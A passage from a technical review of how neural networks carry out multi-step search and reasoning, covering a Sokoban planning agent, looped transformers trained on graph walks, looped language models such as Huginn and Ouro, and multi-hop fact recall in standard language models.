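The extension weights pass along negative values as well as positive ones, which gives the network a form of backtracking. In one 20×20 level, a route grows backward from the target to a fork. Because going straight is stronger than turning, the route continues upward, turns at a wall and runs into another wall. The memory becomes strongly negative at that point, and the extension weights pass the negative value back along the route towards the fork. This weakens the upward branch, so the other branch takes over and eventually connects to the box.

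Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by forcing the negative values near the wall to be positive. The route then continued through the wall, and the network never found the solution. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in cases where a planned push had lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. Making the neighbouring value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The weaker short-term result isn't surprising, because negative values in those channels also serve other purposes, including choosing between competing routes. This is the closest any test on this agent comes to intervening on a single search step, since the researchers changed the state at one square and predicted the next state at its neighbour.

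The network selects a route in its short-term channels. At each square, each direction's channel inhibits the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains active. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to its target, the network settled on one at the sixth tick. When the researchers removed the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels, both routes stayed active.

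The network usually picks the shorter route because it completes that route first, not because it records length. Researchers showed this by writing two partial routes into its memory at the start of a level. One route was 13 squares long and the other seven, and each was missing two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose straight run gave it a stronger signal. With three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. Value iteration compares numbers that include the distance, whereas this network compares routes partly by when it completes them.

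### How many squares a plan grows per tick

The filters limit each growing end of a route to one square per layer evaluation, so it can advance at most three squares per tick and nine per move. A route growing from both ends can close a gap twice as fast.

The actual speed is harder to establish. Taufeeque and colleagues report that on the 20×20 level the plan extends 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target "within the first four steps". If a step is a move, this gives 0.6 to 0.8 squares per tick. But the picture they cite shows the first tick of the second move, according to its caption. That is the fourth tick overall, which would give 1.8 to 2.5 squares per tick. The second reading fits better with their remark that the weights extend a route "a few moves forward per tick", although a few of the squares come from the starting weights.

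An experiment by Bush and colleagues gives an independent estimate of the search's speed. In each of their levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. To avoid this mistake, the search has to reach the end of the corridor and come back before the agent acts. For corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps, respectively, to solve at least half of the levels. Four extra squares therefore needed about one extra thinking step, or three ticks. Because the experiment uses only whole thinking steps, any constant speed between roughly 2.7 and 6 squares per step would give the same results.

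| Evidence | Squares per move | Squares per tick |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set by the filters, for one growing end | 9 | 3 |
| 20×20 level, if "four steps" means four ticks | 5.3 to 7.5 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| 20×20 level, if it means four moves | 1.8 to 2.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Corridor levels | 2.7 to 6 | 0.9 to 2 |
| Net growth of the whole plan during cycles | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Net growth of the whole plan outside cycles | 1.4 | 0.5 |

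The last two rows come from the 2024 study, which counted the squares with a predicted push on hard levels. They show the net change in squares, not how fast the routes grow, because pruning and completed pushes remove squares at the same time. The other estimates come from two different networks. A reasonable summary is that routes grow by about one or two squares per tick at each growing end, which is slower than the architecture allows.

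Distance is also limited by the strength of the signal, whatever the time available. The 2024 network fails on zig-zag levels of 16×16 or larger however many thinking steps it gets. On a 40×40 version of the level with the fork, its routes fade after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept 85% of the signal, only 9% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise 85% to 102% and stop the decay. (The 85% is an illustration, and the real network isn't linear.)

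The researchers tried this by scaling the weights that update the memory. They used a small probe to choose the moves because the original output stage accepts only 10×10 boards. A factor of 1.2 let the network solve the 40×40 level and zig-zags up to 25×25. The main text gives 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but the appendix shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop and the other activations become chaotic, so 1.2 is probably correct. Running this network longer doesn't extend its reach, but strengthening the update does, until the network can no longer erase its mistakes.

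### Which clock the search steps follow

The clock depends on the agent's design. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, and another with nine layers and one tick. Both perform nine layer evaluations per move.

| Network | What repeats within a move | Where the plan develops |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, nine ticks | the same layer | in one layer, over 45 ticks when held still for five moves |
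| Nine layers, one tick | nothing | box routes in layers 6 to 8, agent routes in layers 8 and 9, improving over moves |
| ResNet, 24 blocks, no memory | nothing | box routes improve to about block 10, agent routes to about block 16 |

In the network with nine layers and one tick, the layer is a meaningful label for a search step because the box routes come before the agent's own route. The researchers could alter box routes much more successfully at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Choosing the layer with the best probe would therefore have placed the search step two layers too late. This network also needs more moves to arrive at a plan than the others. The ResNet, an ordinary stack of layers, keeps nothing between moves, so its search steps can only be ordered by layer. In the 2024 study, a smaller ResNet's plan likewise failed to improve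 as the game went on. By contrast, a DRC with one layer and one tick performs a single evaluation per move, and its plan improves from move to move.

For DRC(3,3), the best candidate for the search state is the full set of path channels at a given u. The best candidate for a search step is one layer evaluation, which can extend, weaken or join routes all over the board. But the layers update differently. Only the first and third layers have dedicated channels for pushing a box up, and only the first and second have them for pushing it down. An upward route might therefore go without an update in one of every three evaluations, unless the combined channels make up for it.

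Each route also progresses separately. With four boxes and four targets, as many as eight ends may be growing, and one may advance while another retreats from a wall. In breadth-first search, a single number t measures the progress of the whole search. Here each end has its own number, which can go down. The ordering constraint applies within each end, but not between ends until two of them meet.

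After each push, the weights that take the board as input erase the completed part of the route from the plan, so the plan gets shorter at one end while it may still be growing at the other. An alignment between the algorithm and the network has to include this deletion in the update, or the agent's progress will look like lost search progress.

### What is still unexplained

The researchers couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. Erasing the carried-over contents of all the channels outside the plan, including these 21, lowers the solve rate by about a tenth. Their account also doesn't explain how the agent decides which box to push next. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another, then returns to the first, which saves walking. Moving its starting square by one, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

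Researchers also disagree about whether this is search in the full sense, which means generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns values to alternative plans, and they concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search this way. A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues observed two routes active at once and the inhibition that selects between them. They describe the agent as a learned optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues defined the term.

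The later evidence is stronger for competing plans, because removing the inhibition leaves both routes in place, and weaker for an internal objective. Positive values at targets and negative values at obstacles guide the routes, but the activations leave out the penalty for each move, and the network favours whichever route connects first. Whether this counts as an internal objective depends on how explicit the representation has to be.

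The same kinds of channels and extension weights appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, and most also showed the inhibition between directions. However, all five networks share one architecture and one game. Convolutions on a grid make it easy to store a route square by square and extend it to a neighbouring square, and Sokoban offers obvious starting points at both ends of a route.

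## Looped transformers: how many search steps one loop takes

The Sokoban agent repeats the same layers at every tick, but the number of ticks alone doesn't determine how fast its routes grow. A looped transformer makes it easier to study how many search steps each repetition takes, because its input stays fixed while it runs and attention can connect distant positions. The natural guess is that each loop carries out one search step, so that loop t computes the state Zₜ from Zₜ₋₁ and the schedule is ℓ(t) = t. A search of 20 dependent steps would then need 20 loops, and a network that ran for more loops would search further.

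Several studies from 2026 tested this guess on tasks where every intermediate state has a known correct value. It holds for some trained networks. In others, a loop takes two steps, half a step or none.

In all of these tasks, the network follows a known path, which is the simplest part of search. Each state has exactly one successor, so the network never has to choose a branch, keep alternatives in memory or abandon one. In the graph from the first section, S has two successors, so "which node is one hop from S?" has no single answer. The results apply best to backward chaining in a tree, which also follows a single path, but there the network has to detect when it has reached the end of the path, whereas in these tasks the number of steps is given. The results apply less to breadth-first search or value iteration, where each step updates many nodes.

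### A walk around a shuffled cycle

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) trained small next-token transformers to walk around a cycle of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the 16 edges in shuffled order, then gives a start node and a number of hops H between 1 and 15. In one example, the start is 3, H is 4 and the walk is 3→11→6→2→9, so the answer is 9. The training loss applies only to the output of the last layer, so it does not directly require the network to represent 11, 6 or 2 along the way.

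The researchers compared a 4×8 network (a block of four layers run eight times) with an untied network of 32 layers. The looped network has 3.2 million parameters and the untied one 25.7 million. They trained each from five different random starting points and counted a run as successful if it reached 80% accuracy at every hop length. The result depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights:

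| Training | Looped 4×8 | Untied, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not tested | 2 of 5 |

An untied network can therefore represent a solution, and at the middle learning rate training usually finds one. The looped network learns over a wider range of rates. At 0.0003, it also solved the task sooner, after 45,000 training steps on average, compared with 55,000 for the untied network. But besides sharing weights, the looped networks start with some output weights at zero and add a learned vector that marks the loop number. Without that vector, three of four runs still solved the task.

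How the network divides its depth between layers and loops also matters. At the higher learning rate and an effective depth of 32, the 8×4, 4×8 and 2×16 networks each succeeded in at least four of five runs, while a 16×2 network never did. At an effective depth of 16, the 4×4 and 2×8 networks each succeeded in two of five runs. No network with an effective depth of 8 or less succeeded.

Neither design handled longer walks reliably. On a cycle of 16 nodes, H hops forward lead to the same node as 16 − H hops backward, so no question needs more than eight steps. Sesodia and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 32 nodes, where a question of up to 15 hops needs as many steps as it has hops. The untied network never got past one hop in three runs. The looped network reached six hops in one run, one in another and none in the third.

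Researchers don't yet agree on why looping helps training. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, conjecture that looping changes the shape of the loss so that the network keeps improving on harder patterns after it has learned the easy ones. In their toy experiment, however, one network applies an attention layer once and the other applies it three times, so the benefit could come from the extra depth. Exact weight sharing can also make training harder, so *T-REX* proposes training the layers with independent weights and periodically pulling them toward their average.

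### A staircase and a burst

To see how the networks get to the answer, Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes for each intermediate node on the vector at the position just before the answer. They counted a node as readable at a layer if the probe beat a control trained on shuffled labels by at least 50 percentage points. For walks of four hops, the first layers at which each node became readable were as follows:

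| Training run | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped 4×8, rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Looped 4×8, rate 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied, rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, rate 0.0003, another run | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| Untied, rate 0.001, extra losses | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped networks, a new node appears every few layers, a pattern Sesodia and colleagues call a staircase. In the untied networks, only the start node appears for about 25 layers, and then all four nodes appear within a few layers. In one run, hop 3 becomes readable one layer after the answer. This doesn't violate the ordering constraint, because the constraint doesn't apply to probe results.

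The burst could mean that the walk itself happens in the last layers. Or earlier layers could work at other positions, such as the register tokens in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, and the last layers could collect the results. Probes at a single position can't distinguish these cases.

The extra losses also produce a staircase in an untied network, although its steps are uneven. A staircase requires training to favour progress at intermediate depths, and either shared weights or intermediate losses can make it do so.

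### More loops than hops, and fewer

If each loop took exactly one hop, an eight-hop walk would fail in a network with only four loops. Sesodia and colleagues probed three networks on such walks:

| Network | Loops compared with hops | Progress on an eight-hop walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2×16 | twice as many | about one hop per loop in two of three runs, finished by loop 12 |
| 4×8 | equal | close to one hop per loop in three runs, finished by loop 8 |
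| 8×4 | half as many | several hops per loop in two runs, finished in loop 4 |

Even the 4×8 network doesn't follow the one-to-one schedule exactly. It needs about two loops for the first hop and later makes two hops within one loop. In the third 2×16 run, the answer was readable by loop 10, although the nodes at hops 2 to 7 were never readable.

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that a looped network takes about one hop per loop when it has enough loops and fits several hops into each loop when it doesn't. But the networks with fewer loops have larger blocks, and all three have an effective depth of 32. Eight hops take up to 24 layer evaluations in the 2×16 network and up to 32 in the others, which is three or four per hop. A network that always used three or four layers per hop, regardless of where each loop ended, would produce much the same table. To separate the two explanations, we need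 networks with the same block and different numbers of loops.

The probes also show that one 2×16 network follows a fixed forward routine even when going backward would be shorter. On a 12-hop walk, the backward route would take only four steps. The probes decoded all 12 forward nodes, with a margin over the control of 92 to 96 points, while the margin for the three nodes on the backward route never exceeded 29. This network used all 16 loops for the walk. A 4×8 network that answers 15-hop questions must either take more than one hop per loop or go backward, and this check didn't cover that design.

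### Does the answer depend on the staircase?

In one run of the 4×8 network, an intermediate readout after loop t gives the node at hop t. That node's probability rises from 0.53 at hop 4 to 1.00 at hop 7, and the nodes already passed never get more than 0.10. The probes can still read a passed node for about two more loops, so the output stage evidently picks out the current node from a residual stream that still holds older ones. But the readout followed the walk in only one run for each number of loops. In the other runs, it showed only the final answer, usually after the last loop.

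To test whether the network uses its intermediate states, Sesodia and colleagues copied activations into the original run from a second prompt with the same cycle but a different start node. They did this at the position before the answer and at the answer's first digit. In two of three runs on six-hop walks, the network always gave the second prompt's answer when the swap came after loop 2 or later. In the third run, it always did so when the swap came after loop 6.

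This shows that the state at those positions controls the answer, but not that the state after loop 2 encodes the node at hop 2. A vector that recorded only the other prompt's start node could produce the same result, since the model would then walk the same edges from that start.

Sesodia and colleagues also swapped states between prompts with the same start but different cycles, which is a more demanding test. Suppose the original cycle contains 3→11→6→2→9, as above, and the other contains 3→5→11. After two hops, the other run is at 11. If its state replaces the original's with two hops left, the network should look up 11→6 and 6→2 in the original list and answer 2, which is the answer to neither prompt. The interchange interventions in the first section rely on this kind of prediction. But in this test, the predicted answer rose above chance in only one of five 4×8 runs, where it reached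 19% against 6% for guessing, and in none of the 2×16 networks.

One possible explanation for the failure is that the state records where the next edge is in the shuffled list, which would be the wrong place in another list. Another is that the network keeps part of its progress at positions the swap left unchanged. Either way, the causal evidence is weaker than the staircase suggests. The answer depends on the state, but these swaps don't establish that each loop reads a node from it and looks up the next edge.

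### The training budget sets the speed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, kept the block fixed and varied the number of loops. Their networks read a sequence of moves, such as rearrangements of four objects, and at each position i output the combined effect of the first i moves. This is the finite automaton from the section on depth, with the steps already in the right order. Because every position has its own correct answer, the researchers could measure how far the correct answers extended along the sequence after each loop. They call the point these answers reach the frontier, and its speed v is the number of positions it advances per loop.

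The following results are for a two-layer block. Here n is the length of the sequence:

| Loops allowed in training | Positions per loop needed to finish | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as v ≈ n_train/T_train, where v is the speed in steps per loop and T_train is the number of loops during training. Across 23 networks, speed grew as this ratio to the power 0.98, which is almost exactly proportional. The block has two layers in every row, so a step takes anywhere from about four layer evaluations to half of one. A fixed number of layers per step can't explain this range, so on this task the number of steps in a loop does change with training.

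The first row shows that spare loops slow the network down. The architecture can process four positions per loop, but a network with plenty of loops takes two loops per position. The path-merging transformers with spare layers and Bansal and colleagues' networks on strings of bits behaved the same way.

The rule stops holding when the required speed is too low or too high. On the bit-string task that Bansal and colleagues also used, speed never fell below 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, even with a very large loop budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention can combine several bits without added complexity, so going slower wouldn't make the network simpler. On a harder task, which used a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, the network reached only about 2.5 positions per loop when four were required.

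None of these speeds matches the doubling that the proofs allow. Repeatedly combining moves in pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' shortcuts, would finish a sequence of 32 in five rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with a limit of about log₂ n + 3 loops, which suits this method, but most still moved a frontier forward about two positions per loop. Adding learned position information, which pairing would need, didn't change this.

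A network's speed v also predicts how many loops it should run on a sequence of length n. The logarithmic budget gives a small network eight loops for a sequence of 32, and with those it answered 69% of positions correctly. With 16 loops, which is 32 divided by its speed of 2, it answered 97% correctly. By 48 loops, accuracy had fallen to 78%, the same overthinking seen in the maze solvers. The n/v rule gave a loop count close to the best one found by trying them all.

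### Changing the speed of a trained network

A trained network keeps its method but changes its speed when it is trained further with a different loop budget. Zhang and colleagues took networks trained with n loops and continued training them with the logarithmic budget, which raised their speed from one position per loop to 2.0 or 2.4, depending on the task. Retraining in the other direction slowed networks from 2.4 to 1.2. All four runs of each experiment succeeded, whereas only 8 of 22 runs trained from scratch on the rearrangements of five objects did.

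The researchers found evidence that the frontier is a chain of search steps by replacing the state at one position after one loop and letting the remaining loops finish. In each of two networks, they tried 72 combinations of position and loop, and the errors spread only to later positions every time. Later positions that the frontier had already passed kept their answers, while those it hadn't reached became wrong. The boundary between them moved at the frontier's measured speed. This is stronger evidence for a schedule than Sesodia and colleagues' swaps, because it shows which steps depend on the altered one and when they stop depending on it.

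A test can miss the schedule when a network finishes early. In 50 networks from a different set, skipping any single loop left every solved example correct, because the networks had finished early and settled at or near a fixed point, where another loop changes almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues prove that skipping loops, or comparing one loop with the next, gives no information about the algorithm once the state has stopped changing, so a test has to examine the loops in which the frontier is still moving.

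On looped versus untied networks, their results are less favourable to looping than Sesodia and colleagues'. They compared networks with an effective depth of 12 on sequences of 64, twice the training length:

| Task and size of the untied network | Looped | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Four objects, same width | 21% | 26% |
| Four objects, same number of parameters | 21% | 15% |
| Five objects, same width | 10% | 15% |
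| Five objects, same number of parameters | 10% | 5% |

Looping therefore helped only when both networks had the same number of parameters, whereas Sesodia and colleagues' looped network beat an untied one with eight times as many parameters. The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0003 for networks of this size, and at that rate the untied network succeeded in four of five runs on the cycle task. All the scores in the table are also low, so the comparison is between networks that mostly fail at this length.

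### Loops that advance two nodes, one or none

If the training budget fully determined the speed, networks with the same budget would all move at the same rate. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that they don't. They trained two-layer blocks on walks of one to eight hops, always with eight loops or always with six, and again supervised only the final answer. They then took an intermediate readout after every loop on 5,120 eight-hop examples and recorded the most common answer. From the changes they list between one loop and the next, we can work out how far along the path each readout was:

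| Network | Loop 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight loops, run 11 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight loops, run 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight loops, run 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Six loops, run 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – |

In run 11, a loop can advance one node, two nodes or none. Every loop uses the same weights, so the difference must come from the state that enters the loop. Five of the twelve networks with eight loops did advance one node at every loop, and a schedule of one node per loop describes their readouts well.

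Run 0 is harder to interpret. Its readout stays near the start for five loops and then jumps seven nodes. The jump doesn't show that one loop took seven search steps, because the network may be computing the walk in a form that the output stage can't read, as in Sesodia and colleagues' runs with unreadable middle hops.

Run 5 also doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' rule that networks move only as fast as they need to. Covering eight hops in eight loops requires one hop per loop, but this network moves two hops per loop and then waits. Zhang and colleagues supervise every position and increase the number of loops with the length of the input, while Wu and colleagues supervise one answer and give short and long walks the same number of loops. Either difference might explain the disagreement. In both studies, the loop budget sets a minimum speed that a network has to reach to finish its longest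 training problems.

### Making a frozen loop take one hop or two

Since the state decides how far a loop advances, changing the state should change the step size. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding a linear map J before a loop and training only the map. If F is the trained block and hₜ is the state after loop t, the next state is

hₜ₊₁ = F(J(hₜ)).

J transforms the vector at each token position separately, so it can't move information between positions. Edge lookups still have to happen inside F, whose weights don't change.

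They ran the six-loop network from run 6 on an eight-hop question, which brought it to the correct answer, node u. They then ran one more loop with a map trained to produce the node either one or two hops after u. Without a map, the extra loop moved one hop in 48.2% of cases. With the one-hop map, it did so in 99.6%, and with the two-hop map it moved two hops in 98.2%. One loop of this block can therefore move one or two hops with the same block weights.

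The next experiments show how the state sets the step size. An attention head has a pattern, which sets how much it reads from each position, and values, the contents it reads there. Suppose the network is about to move from C to D in run 1 and from A to B in run 2, and the graph in run 2 has the edge C→E. Copying the pattern from run 1 into run 2 should make the head read the edge from C in run 2's graph, so the answer should be E. Copying the head's whole output should give D, the answer from run 1. Wu and colleagues got E in 77.8% of cases when they copied the pattern and D in 80.9% when they copied the output.

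They then ran the same question with the one-hop map and with the two-hop map, and swapped only the attention patterns in the block's second layer. Putting the two-hop patterns into the one-hop run raised the share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. Putting the one-hop patterns into the two-hop run raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. So the step size depends largely on where the second layer reads. In one of Zhang and colleagues' two-layer blocks, however, first-layer attention does nearly all of the passing of results between positions. An alignment that fits one looped network may therefore not fit another, even if both have two-layer blocks and follow a chain of steps.

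These percentages are averages over three networks that Wu and colleagues chose because their readouts showed both one-hop and two-hop loops, so the figures don't describe a typical network. Their other experiments suggest that J can mostly trigger only steps the network has already learned. In three other six-loop networks, where the readout moves two nodes per loop, using the two-hop map twice in a row worked in 85 to 98% of cases, while using the one-hop map twice worked in only 18 to 23%.

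A controlled comparison supports this. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-loop networks from the same starting weights. One network in each pair had to give the right answer only after loop 8, while the other had to give the right node after every loop. They then trained new maps for both:

| Training | Extra loop without a map | One hop with a map | Two hops with a map |
|---|---|---|---|
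| Final answer only | stays at the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Correct node after every loop | moves one hop | 100% | 13.2% |

Supervising every loop produces the one-to-one schedule and makes the one-hop step very reliable, but it makes the two-hop step harder to obtain.

Steering also becomes less accurate when it is repeated. In the network from run 6, applying the one-hop map before each extra loop gave an accuracy of 99.6% after one loop, 93.6% after two, 57.9% after three and 20.5% after four. After eight extra loops, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten nodes. The researchers had trained each map for a single extra loop, so the state after a steered loop may not be one that the map and the block can handle. Maps trained for repeated use, on smaller graphs, stayed accurate for more loops but also lost accuracy outside their training range. On held-out cycles, their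 accuracy was 97% for loops 9 to 16 and 35% for loops 17 to 32.

### Loops in language models

Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, a block of four that it repeats, and two closing layers, so 32 loops take 132 layer evaluations. Ouro, a family of smaller models, loops its entire stack of layers. Ordinary text doesn't come with a list of correct intermediate states, so researchers have mostly studied how these models' activations change from loop to loop.

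Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops on grade-school maths problems. In three of them (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama with an added loop), the state after the block quickly stopped changing. If the block returns the state it received, each layer inside it also receives the same input in every loop, so each layer has its own fixed point and the activations repeat the same cycle. The state of the fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* supports this split. It measures how small differences between states grow or shrink, and finds that Huginn converges in every dimension and that Ouro is mildly chaotic.

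Blayney and colleagues also found that a loop often repeats the stages of a whole ordinary transformer. In ordinary models, some layers mix information between positions, middle layers hold the representations most useful for other tasks, and late layers sharpen the prediction of the next token. Ouro goes through such a sequence in each loop. If the prediction is read out partway through a later loop, its accuracy falls in the early layers and recovers in the late ones, because the early layers turn the state from a next-token prediction back into something the block can work on again. Huginn is the exception, since its pattern of mixing matches none of the ordinary models they compared it with.

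These stages describe the kind of work each layer does, not whether a loop advances a chain of reasoning. Huginn's states became more useful to a probe answering multiple-choice science questions for about ten loops, then stopped improving. Those loops could be ten steps of reasoning or ten rounds of improving the same answer.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked more directly for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn. They read the state after each block both by applying the output stage to it and by decoding it through the model's closing layers. They found little sign of one reasoning step per loop, but the readouts went through repeated cycles.

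Sesodia and colleagues offer two explanations for the contrast with their own networks. First, even their networks gave a readable node after every loop in only one run for each number of loops, though probes could read the nodes in most runs. A readout like Lu and colleagues' would therefore have missed the walk in most of the networks that do walk. Second, Huginn's developers picked a new number of loops at each training step and sent the error signal back through only the last eight, so the number of steps per loop never had a fixed budget to adapt to.

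A third possibility, based on Zhang and colleagues' argument about fixed points, is that a model such as Huginn settles within a few loops. Any chain of steps would then have to happen before it settles, and measurements averaged over all the loops would mostly describe a state that has stopped changing.

### Ouro following a letter

Wu and colleagues gave Ouro a language task where every intermediate step is known. The 2.6-billion-parameter version reads ten shuffled sentences, such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob", and has to say who holds the letter after a given number of transfers. They fine-tuned it with four loops on questions of one to four transfers. On eight-transfer questions, it got 0 of 256 right. After they froze the model and trained a linear map that acts before loops 2, 3 and 4, the model got 251 right.

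The effect here also came through attention patterns. Copying the patterns of 16 heads in loop 4 from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers, and copying them from the unsteered run into the steered one left no correct answers. In another test, two prompts had different lists and asked about different starting people. From the first prompt's starting person, both lists took a letter along the same path for seven transfers, then to different people at the eighth. When the researchers copied the patterns from the first prompt's run into the second's, the model answered in 71.1% of cases with the person eight transfers from the first prompt's starting person in the second list. This places the last lookup in loop 4, at heads in layers 41, 43 and 47 of the block.

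It doesn't show where the other seven lookups happen. If the model takes them one at a time, four loops must average two transfers each, and the block has enough layers that several transfers could fit into one loop. The map's training also included eight-transfer questions, so the questions it answered at that length were no longer than those it had practised. Wu and colleagues couldn't confirm that the test cycles were absent from the fine-tuning data, and they tested only one fine-tuned model.

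On a second task, Ouro's schedule depended on how it was trained. The model has to repeatedly remove the leftmost pair of neighbouring antonyms from a list of words and report which pair it removed at a given step. When the researchers supervised every loop, the model removed one pair per loop. When they supervised only the answer after loop 4, it already had 255 of 256 answers right by loop 3, even though some questions asked about the fourth removal. Training on the final answer alone therefore didn't teach it to do one removal per loop.

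The letter task results appear to conflict with Blayney and colleagues' finding that attention patterns barely change from loop to loop. A model that follows a path one lookup at a time has to read a different sentence for each transfer, so the relevant attention patterns have to change. Blayney and colleagues used maths problems and averaged their comparison over all heads, which could hide changes in a few heads at one position. Wu and colleagues also used a different size of Ouro. Comparing the patterns of the 16 heads across loops on the letter task would show whether the two findings conflict. Training probes on Huginn for each holder of the letter would test whether Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning because the model doesn't reason that way or because their readouts couldn't detect it.

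## Language models: steps spread over layers or written out as text

Unlike Huginn and Ouro, most language models have separate weights for each layer and run each layer once per token. Such a model can carry out a chain of dependent steps either by spreading them over its layers while it computes a single token, or by writing each result as text and reading it back when it computes the next token.

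### Two facts in one pass

The best-studied chains in these models have two steps. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires a lookup from the song to John Lennon and another from him to Yoko Ono. Researchers call the middle entity, here Lennon, the bridge. The lookups form a two-hop path whose edges are facts stored in the model's weights, not listed in the prompt.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge and the answer inside six models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model may have learned to associate "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono, so for each model they dropped the questions it could still answer when part of the first hop was removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

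To read an activation, they copied it into a second prompt, which briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x". The copied vector replaces the one at the placeholder, and the model continues by describing whatever the vector encodes. They repeated this for every layer and recorded the first layer at which the right entity appeared. The table gives the averages for questions that the models answered correctly:

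| Model | Layers | Bridge, at the end of the song title | Answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

The first hop therefore seems to happen in earlier layers than the second. Between the two hops, information has to move from the title to the end of the question. At least one of three tests detected this transfer in 78 to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. One test blocks attention between the two positions for seven consecutive layers and checks whether the model still gives the answer.

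At the end of the question, however, the bridge becomes readable after the answer on average. This happens at layer 14.3 in Llama 3 8B, slightly after the answer, and at layer 35.2 in the 70B model, well after it. Each average covers only the questions where the method found the entity, so the averages for the bridge and the answer may come from different questions. The model may also pass the bridge along in a form that the method can't read.

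### When the first hop comes too late

Models often answer both halves of a question correctly but fail when the halves are combined. Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge, the answer to the first half, sometimes appears too late. An untied model can use a fact only in the layers that store it, so a layer that could turn "Lennon" into "Ono" can't do so if "Lennon" appears after it. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures, compared with 8.9 in successes. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

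A back-patching experiment tested the explanation more directly. The model ran on the question once, then ran on it again with the activation from one position in a late layer inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This let the model use its early layers a second time, much like an extra loop in a looped transformer, but without any training for it.

For each failed question, Biran and colleagues tried back-patching between different pairs of source and target layers and counted a success if any pair produced the right answer. This corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. In Llama 3 8B, it corrected 39% when they patched the end of the title and 47% when they patched the end of the question. Some of these corrections may be luck, since a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers to try. The researchers note that back-patching isn't a practical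 way to run a model because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

### Three and four hops

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested longer chains on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They sorted questions by whether the model answered the whole question and each of its single hops. From their counts, we can work out how often a model answered the whole question when it had every single hop right:

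| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 44% of 531 | 27% of 499 | 19% of 220 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% of 1,029 | 41% of 807 | 41% of 672 |

Both models are small, and GPT-J dates from 2021, so the table doesn't show how many hops the largest models of 2026 can take without writing out the steps. Some of the successes may also come from shortcuts.

On two-hop questions, the bridge usually became readable before the answer, as in the earlier study. On four-hop questions, the order often reversed. In Llama 3 8B, the answer was readable at the end of the question by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge became readable at the subject's name by layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion, and they found it with and without filters that remove noisy readings from early layers.

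If the model computed the answer from the bridge, the early answer would break the ordering constraint from the first section. The early answer probably doesn't come from the chain. Suppose a question ends by asking for the capital of the country where some author was born. For a model trained on a lot of text, the words "capital of the country" are enough to produce a few well-known capitals as candidates, and one of them may be right. A later layer could then choose among these candidates using the information the model has retrieved about the author.

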